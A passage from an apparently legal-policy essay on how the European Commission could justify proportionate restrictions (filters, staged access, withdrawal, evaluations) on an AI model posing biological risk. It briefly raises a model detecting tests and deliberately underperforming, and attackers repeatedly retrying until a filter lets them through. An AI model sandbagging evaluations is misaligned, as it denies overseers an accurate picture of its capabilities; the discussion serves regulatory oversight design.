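The filters would block clearly dangerous requests. Under staged access, only vetted laboratories could use the model for any advanced biology, while everyone else could use it for other purposes. The provider runs one service worldwide, so both measures would apply everywhere. Withdrawing the model from the EU market would remove less of the risk because it would stay on sale elsewhere, and a virus made on another continent could still reach Europe.

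The provider will probably first point out that most of the experts put the risk below the Commission's threshold. The median of the five estimates is 1 in 100,000, which the Commission accepts, but the two higher estimates raise the mean to about 1 in 2,500, which is above the threshold. If the Commission used the mean without justifying it, it would seem to have chosen the average that gave it the answer it wanted. It should explain why the higher estimates deserve weight, for instance because those two experts had watched novices fail at the steps that the model explains well. If its explanation is convincing, the dispute moves to the measures themselves.

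### How much testing the Commission may require

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, February 2026) applies the proportionality test to the evaluations that AI providers must carry out. Nine of its 22 authors work at the AI Office, and most of the others come from research institutes, universities and companies. The views are personal and do not bind the Commission.

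Mougan and colleagues measure an evaluation's effectiveness by its informational value, meaning how much it reveals about the risk in question. They suggest four criteria:

- *realistic*: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human error;
- *sensitive*: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails;
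- *specific*: it measures abilities that matter for the particular risk;
- *rigorous*: it follows measurement science, so that its results are valid and reliable.

To be suitable, an evaluation must reach a minimum level of effectiveness. A suitable evaluation is also necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as effective. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation and any intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

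Suppose one test costs €50,000 and detects 50% of dangerous models, another costs €200,000 and detects 80%, and a third costs €300,000 and detects 70%. The €300,000 test is unnecessary, because the €200,000 test detects more for less money. The two cheaper tests are both on the Pareto frontier, where a regulator cannot detect more dangerous models without imposing a greater burden, so the necessity test provides no basis for choosing between them.

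That choice belongs to the balancing step. Mougan and colleagues would consider the latest estimate of the model's risk, confidence in that estimate, the provider's size, and how far the provider has created its own constraints. On that view, a company that schedules a release for next week has a weak case for objecting that a two-month test takes too long.

To limit the burden, they recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. They apply this to a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and compare three tests for it. HonestCyberEval gives the model the relevant code, in which researchers have planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, but success on the test is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to security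 experts' working conditions and includes a wider range of tasks, but evaluators have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the strongest statistical results, apparently at the highest cost. Each can offer a level of information that neither of the others provides more cheaply, so all three are on the frontier of cost and information.

The paper does not quantify how burdensome or informative these tests are. It leaves open how much information is the minimum, when two tests count as equally effective, and how to make tests less burdensome without losing information. It also says the final choice requires a normative judgment.

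The step-by-step approach works only if failing a test shows that a model lacks the capability, which is doubtful if the model detects that it is being tested and underperforms. The first test, which points the model to the faulty code, may also be unnecessary for the strongest models. Some of them have already broken into real companies' systems, so this test would reveal very little, and the Commission could reasonably start with a harder one.

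Mougan and colleagues discuss only evaluations, not what the Commission may demand after a bad result. Their frontier is still useful for comparing mitigations if informational value is replaced with the share of risk each mitigation removes, though that share is usually even harder to estimate.

In the pathogen case, the provider's best challenge to the laboratory trial is that it would probably settle nothing. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a specialised laboratory. With success rates as low as in that study, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 10% by the usual statistical standards. The provider could fairly call a smaller trial a burden that would yield little information.

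The Commission would reply that the experts disagree mainly about whether written help leads to success in the laboratory, and that no written test can answer that. It could also reduce the number of participants needed by choosing tasks that more novices complete. Article 92 lets it run the trial itself with outside experts, so the provider would mainly have to give access and support. The trial would very probably survive a challenge if the Commission designed it to answer this question and set an end date.

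But a trial does not protect anyone while it is running. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of the experts surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk. An audit can reduce risk only if somebody acts on the results. If the provider offers more testing as a milder alternative to filters, the offer should fail for the same reason as the pesticide makers' offer of monitoring.

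### Stronger safeguards and security

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes adjusting the strictness of requirements on data, transparency, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. It borrows a rule from safety engineering that a company must reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company should not deploy the product.

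Teichmann developed these criteria mainly for *high-risk systems*, the AI Act's category for products with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or managing a power grid. They apply only partly to general-purpose models. Matching safeguards to severity and uncertainty carries over, since the Code of Practice also requires up-to-date methods and a safety margin for uncertainty. Human oversight is harder to transfer. A hospital can have a doctor check each diagnosis, but the provider of a general-purpose model cannot check every answer and may not know what its customers use the model for.

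The engineering rule also differs from the necessity test in that it would require a provider to adopt any cheap improvement, even after the risk had fallen to a tolerable level. In the pathogen case, if the Commission aims for a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 20,000 and the filters achieve that, it cannot justify a further burden as necessary for that aim. It would need to state a stricter aim or rely on a separate duty in the act.

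The provider might argue that the filters are useless, because determined users will find ways around them, and that they harm students and doctors with innocent questions. To be suitable, the filters only have to reduce the danger, as the limits on MMT only had to reduce exposure to a suspect additive. The security measures protect against someone stealing the model and running it without filters, so filters cannot replace them. On the higher estimate, spending €10 million a year would prevent 80 to 95 expected deaths, at little more than €100,000 each. On the lower estimate, the cost per death prevented would be 100 times as high, which is still hard to call manifestly excessive when the harm could be so severe.

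The provider would do better to propose a cheaper design. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code says that more efficient means deserve recognition if providers can demonstrate that they are at least as safe. It also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful medical abilities. The Commission should therefore specify the protection it wants and let the provider choose how to achieve it. Such a demand would probably survive a challenge, and could stay in force as long as the model was available and the risk was too high.

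The filters' effectiveness is easy to overstate. If a filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests, an attacker who tries 50 times still has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once, assuming that each attempt is independent:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A provider that wants to avoid a stricter measure should test how many persistent attackers eventually succeed. The percentage of blocked requests is a poor measure of this unless the provider also detects repeated attempts and closes the accounts responsible.

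### Staged or delayed release

In the pathogen case, staged access is the only measure that meets the Commission's threshold even on unfavourable assumptions. The provider will answer that the extra protection is small and expensive. If the filters perform at their worst and staged access at its best, staged access prevents about 9.5 additional expected deaths over six months on the higher estimate, at a cost of roughly €3 million per death prevented. On the lower estimate, that cost exceeds €300 million. If the filters already remove 95% of the risk, the Commission may not need staged access.

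The Commission's best defence is that nobody yet knows how well the filters work. At worst, they would leave a 1 in 5,000 chance, four times the level the Commission accepts. The provider can hardly call staged access an extreme demand, because the Code gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. Signatories have also promised to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. That promise does not bind them to the Commission's threshold, but it makes it awkward for them to argue that holding back a model is disproportionate in principle.

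Staged access would probably survive a challenge for six months if the Commission had stated its threshold beforehand and would lift the restriction once tests showed that the filters were good enough. It would be harder to defend if the Commission also made biologists at small universities wait months for vetting, since faster checks would protect people equally well. A complete delay would probably fail, because the provider could point out that someone who uses the model to draft contracts doesn't add to the biological risk.

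The provider would have a weaker case if it planned to let anyone download the model. Users could then remove the filters, and the provider could not recall the copies, so the milder measures would no longer work after release. The Commission could therefore justify asking the provider to offer the model only through its own service at first, even if it could not justify delaying that service. It would need to revisit the restriction as testing progressed, because otherwise the mere possibility of misuse could keep any model from open release.

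### Withdrawal from the EU market

Withdrawal is suitable, because it would make the model harder for attackers in the EU to access. But in the pathogen case, filters are much cheaper and more effective. They cost €10 million a year and remove at least 80% of the risk, whereas withdrawal costs €400 million and removes at most 75%. Even on the higher estimate, withdrawal would cost at least €5 million per expected death prevented.

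The Commission's best defence of withdrawal from the EU market is that it controls market access but not how well a company maintains its filters. In the beef case, the judges accepted a complete export ban when they could not trust British inspections. The Commission could argue that a filter that failed unnoticed would offer no protection, and that withdrawal does not depend on the provider's competence.

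That argument would probably not be enough against a cooperative provider that had offered a safeguard outsiders could test. The British authorities could not trace their cattle in 1996, so the milder alternatives were unworkable. The Commission would have a much better case if the provider refused to install filters, or if testers repeatedly broke them and the provider had no fix. A short suspension might also be upheld in an emergency, for example if attackers were using a stolen model and shutting down the service would stop them.

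A recital in the AI Act describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing a provider's obligations (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). A provider could therefore argue that the Commission may not withdraw a model from a company that has complied with all of its obligations. The Commission would reply that Article 55 obliges providers to mitigate systemic risks, so a provider that leaves an unacceptable risk in place has not complied. This is a good answer if the Commission has said what risk it considers acceptable.

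### When the same capability is available elsewhere

Providers may object that a restriction is pointless because attackers can use an open model or a foreign service instead. Under the Pfizer judgment, a measure can be suitable even if it addresses only a smaller cause of a problem. The availability of these alternatives therefore does not make a restriction unsuitable, though it does affect how much protection the restriction gives.

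The experts in the pathogen case counted only attacks that would otherwise have failed. If a rival then released a similar model for download, and three-quarters of those attacks could succeed with it, the additional risk from the provider's model would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000 on the higher estimate. Filters that removed 80% of that risk would reduce it to 1 in 20,000, the level the Commission accepts, so staged access would no longer be necessary. The case for restricting this provider would be weaker even though the public would be in more danger than before.

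The Code follows similar logic for security. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since thieves would gain little by stealing it. The commitment on safety measures such as filters has no such exemption. That difference makes sense because a polished service that coaches beginners may add to the danger even if skilled people can already run a comparable model themselves.

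Mougan and colleagues include consistent and systematic implementation in their account of suitability, so a provider could also complain that the Commission had restricted its model while ignoring equally dangerous ones. It might cite ESM3, a model for designing proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 seems to escape the duties for systemic risk because the act is ambiguous and the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines. The Commission could reply that designing proteins is different from coaching a novice through laboratory work, and that a gap in the legislation does not prevent it from acting where it has power. This reply would not work if the Commission had treated two general-purpose models with similar results differently, unless it could explain why.

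The objection that a substitute would make a restriction ineffective is weaker if the substitute does not exist yet. If an open model is likely to catch up in six months, a restriction may still give governments and laboratories that time to prepare. The restriction should lapse or change when the open model arrives, because the Commission would otherwise be relying on an outdated estimate.

### Benefits that a restriction would take away

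In Pfizer, the court gave health priority over economic interests, but that priority does not settle a case in which the measure itself would lead to deaths. Suppose medical researchers show that the model would save 60 lives a year in Europe through faster diagnosis and drug development. On the higher estimate, withdrawing the model would prevent 50 to 75 expected deaths from an attack, which could be slightly more or slightly fewer than the deaths it would lead to. On the lower estimate, withdrawal would prevent less than one expected death and still lead to 60.

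Staged access looks much better in this comparison because vetted laboratories could keep working. If it delayed only 5% of the medical benefit, the delay would cause about 1.5 deaths over six months. On the higher estimate, staged access could prevent up to 9.5 more deaths than the filters alone. On the lower estimate, it would cause more deaths than it prevented, and the Commission would have to argue that society should accept more expected deaths to avoid a disaster on that scale.

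Medicines law treats benefits similarly. *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001) explains that an authority may keep a medicine on the market despite harmful effects because of its therapeutic benefits, and that this reason may disappear if the benefits do. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure for weighing a model's benefits before release. The Commission should still record the expected benefits and how far each measure would reduce them, to avoid repeating its mistake over fipronil.

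Providers have a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits of their models, and regulators may exaggerate the danger. An unsupported claim that a model will "cure cancer" deserves no more weight than an unsupported claim that it will cause a pandemic. A provider would have a much stronger case if it could name the hospitals and research projects that rely on the model and show that they could not switch to another one.

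### How long "temporary" should last

Courts have allowed provisional measures to continue while the scientific uncertainty lasts. Even six months can be very costly for an AI provider, because newer models may replace the restricted one before the measure ends. But if the Commission lets a restriction expire automatically, it may release a dangerous capability just because a slow trial has not finished.

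A restriction that lapsed after six months unless the Commission renewed it with new reasons would reduce both problems. The Commission could also specify in advance what would end the restriction sooner. In the pathogen case, it might lift staged access if independent testers confirmed that the filters removed at least 95% of the risk, or if the laboratory trial gave good grounds for rejecting the higher estimate. Under the Code, providers are already expected to do something similar by describing the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold.

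Staged access also helps produce some of the missing evidence. The Code suggests expanding access gradually in light of monitoring, which would show how often the filters obstruct legitimate research. It would show much less about how well the filters withstand attack, since vetted scientists are not trying to build weapons. The Commission would therefore need to arrange adversarial testing during the same six months. If it arranged none and then renewed the restriction because the uncertainty remained, a court might well find the renewal disproportionate.

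### Who has to produce the evidence

Once the Commission has completed the evaluation required by Article 93, much of the burden of producing evidence shifts in practice to the provider. A company that wants filters instead of staged access has to give the Commission some reason to believe that the filters work, and the company usually has the best data. In the neonicotinoid case, doubts about whether deflectors would contain the dust counted against the pesticide makers.

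Providers that sign the Code have already agreed to supply much of this evidence. Before releasing a model, they must explain to the AI Office in detail why they consider its risks acceptable, report the results of the relevant evaluations, and describe each safeguard and its limitations. They must also compare the risks with and without the safeguards. These demands are reasonable because a provider can test its own filters far more easily than an outsider can.

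The Commission could not demand proof of zero risk. It should instead ask for evidence that the risk is below a stated threshold, and accept simpler evidence from a small company if that is enough for a sound decision.

Judges review a decision on the facts available when it was made, so a provider that withholds a favourable test result until the trial may be too late to benefit from it. But in Alpharma the Court of First Instance also counted facts that should have been available to the institution at the time (paragraph 248), which works against the Commission if it ignores evidence within its reach.

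The Commission should not simply accept what a provider submits, either. According to Uuk, the November open letter objects that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and it calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Code gives the AI Office a modest start by requiring signatories to provide at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five samples may expose a badly designed test, but they cannot confirm a claim that filters stop 95% of attackers. To confirm that, the Commission would have to repeat the test or have independent experts do so.
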